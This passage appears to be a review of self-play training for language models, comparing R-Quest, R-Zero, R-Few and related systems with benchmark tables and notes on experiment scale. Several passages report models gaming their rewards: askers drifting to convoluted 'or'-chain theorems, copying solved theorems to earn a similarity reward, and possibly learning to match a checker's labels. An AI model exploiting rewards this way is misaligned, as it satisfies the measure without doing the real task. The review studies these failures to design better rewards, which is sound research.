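To detect repetition, a frozen copy of the starting model compares each question with eight others chosen at random from the batch. A single match removes the reward. If a type makes up a fraction f of the batch, a question of that type passes with probability about (1 − f)^8, which is 43% when f is 10% and 6% when f is 30%. A question that resembles only a few others therefore has little risk of losing its reward, but a type that dominates the batch receives almost no reward. Using 16 comparisons reduced repetition further but lowered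 the mathematics scores, possibly because it also removed harder versions of familiar problems.

The table shows average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, taken from the best of five rounds for each subject.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 58.79 | 28.79 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| With the repetition check only | 50.27 | 61.28 | 31.53 |
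| With the validity check only | 51.02 | 61.98 | 31.80 |
| Both checks, validity checker frozen | 49.93 | 61.85 | 32.39 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |

Over ten rounds, R-Zero's mathematics score fell to 34.60, well below the untrained model's, while R-Quest's rose to 51.92. The paper emphasises this 17.32-point gap, but it mainly reflects how badly R-Zero collapses. Stopping R-Zero at its peak in the third round would leave it only 2.82 points below R-Quest's best, although R-Quest also removes the need to know when to stop. Without the validity check, training still collapsed in the later rounds, but without the repetition check it declined only mildly.

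GPT-5.6-Sol labelled at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid from the fourth round on. Since the same model labelled the practice questions, the asker and answerer may partly have learned to match its labels. In round ten, the checker caught 86.36% of the invalid questions in a set of 297 kept out of training, but its balanced accuracy of 72.93% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

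Valid questions didn't guarantee correct labels either. In round ten, the majority answer was right for 54.69% of R-Quest's valid questions, compared with 2.06% for R-Zero, but almost half of R-Quest's labels were still wrong or missing.

R-Quest needs a stronger model only before self-play begins, for its checker. Other systems use a program to check validity. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), which trains models on long tasks, discards tasks whose completion can't be verified and gives the asker zero reward for them. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the asker gets no reward unless standard software can solve its optimisation problem. In both systems, withholding the reward discourages the asker from writing tasks that fail the check.

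### What a little human data adds

Yu and colleagues use human-written material to keep the questions from drifting. Their system, R-Few, takes roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. R-Few shows some of these examples to the asker and trains the answerer on both human and generated questions, chosen by pass rate.

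The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner trained on the whole collection.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 1% of the human-written questions, R-Few scored 1.7 points higher than R-Zero at 4B and 1.4 points higher at 8B. Using 5% added another 0.8 and 1.6 points. That put the 8B model slightly ahead of General-Reasoner, which uses all of the questions, but it would trail without AMC, a benchmark of competition problems. At 4B, General-Reasoner was still 3.6 points ahead. SPICE, which uses web documents instead of human-written questions, scored higher than R-Few at 4B and lower at 8B.

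The human examples also kept the questions to a normal length. R-Zero's questions lost nearly half their variety, measured by distinct pairs of words, in the first 50 steps. The measure later recovered, but only because the questions had become very long, and a longer text contains more distinct pairs. The added length also made the questions harder to answer, but it didn't make them require deeper reasoning. R-Few's questions became harder too, but their length and variety stayed stable.

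### Valid questions that teach little

A validity filter can't remove questions that are sound but not worth answering. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every proof. The asker receives one of 3,323 theorems that the answerer hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler, related one as practice. When the asker's reward depended only on how often the answerer succeeded, it drifted towards lengthy, convoluted theorems over a long training run. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The answerer could prove many of these, which gave it more to train on but didn't help it prove more of the originals.

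Bailey and colleagues therefore added a "Guide", a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. The asker's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, the questions stayed close to the originals in length and form. The researchers extrapolated the training curves and estimated that the model would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This measured benefit of 1.6 points is small, since the estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data are used to fit the curves.

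Showing the asker an unsolved theorem mattered more. Without either the Guide or these targets, self-play did no better than training on the original theorems alone. Both remedies introduce human choices. The targets came mostly from human-written problems. The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after looking for flaws in the theorems generated during a long trial run, and told it to mark down theorems with those flaws.

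*RISE* (2026) reports a similar drift in questions about images. Rewarding difficulty without controlling quality led to questions that required arbitrary estimates of quantities, and this uncertainty made the answers hard both to get right and to verify.

A better reward can still improve training when a program already filters the questions. *CompassPlay* (2026) keeps the same game as Absolute Zero, but the asker earns more if practising on its question would change the answerer in the same direction as practising on 32 chosen mathematics problems. Over three runs, the new reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. However, the mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as they improved, and the 32 problems came with solutions, so the asker could also learn from the reward which subject to prepare for.

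When the researchers applied the idea to Lean, they compared each practice theorem with the solved theorem the asker had just seen. The asker learned to copy the solved theorem, and 96% of its usable theorems were near-copies by iteration 75. Lean accepted the proofs because nothing was wrong with the theorems. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

Even when the questions are sound, training on a model's own marks works less well than training on the true solutions. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles with exactly one solution each instead of a model that asks questions. A 4B Gemma model that judged its own answers improved from 31.0% to at most 44.8%, while training with the true solutions took it to 53.3%. A 12B model nearly closed the gap, reaching 52.8% compared with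 53.6% using the true solutions, but this took a more compute-intensive procedure in which it criticised and revised its answers.

### How large were the experiments?

The evidence about collapse comes from small models and mostly short runs.

| Source | Model size | Longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | 4B | 700 steps |
| Li and colleagues | 3B and 4B | 10 rounds, or 150 steps for the answerer |
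| Yu and colleagues | 4B and 8B | 100 steps for the answerer, 50 for the asker |
| Bailey and colleagues | 7B | more than 230 rounds |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | 7B | 200 steps |

A round means different things in different systems. In R-Quest it is 15 updates of the answerer, while in Bailey and colleagues' system it includes eight attempts at each of the 3,323 theorems. The drift towards chains of alternatives became clear only after about four million generated attempts, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. J-Zero improved steadily for ten rounds, which is too few to rule out a later decline. The largest model in Absolute Zero had 14 billion parameters, and nobody has shown whether larger models would collapse later, sooner or not at all.

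Bailey and colleagues mention one use by a frontier laboratory: Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, on a Gemini model's variations of a hard problem. The Gemini model stayed fixed, so only AlphaProof, the answerer, learned. In Bailey and colleagues' test, a fixed asker was better than none but worse than a trained one, because the answerer soon mastered everything the fixed asker wrote. Researchers at Meta, Google and Tencent have published work on self-play or self-training, including SPICE, Qi and colleagues' puzzles and R-Few, but these papers describe experiments, not the training of a released model. Laboratories may use such games without publishing the details.
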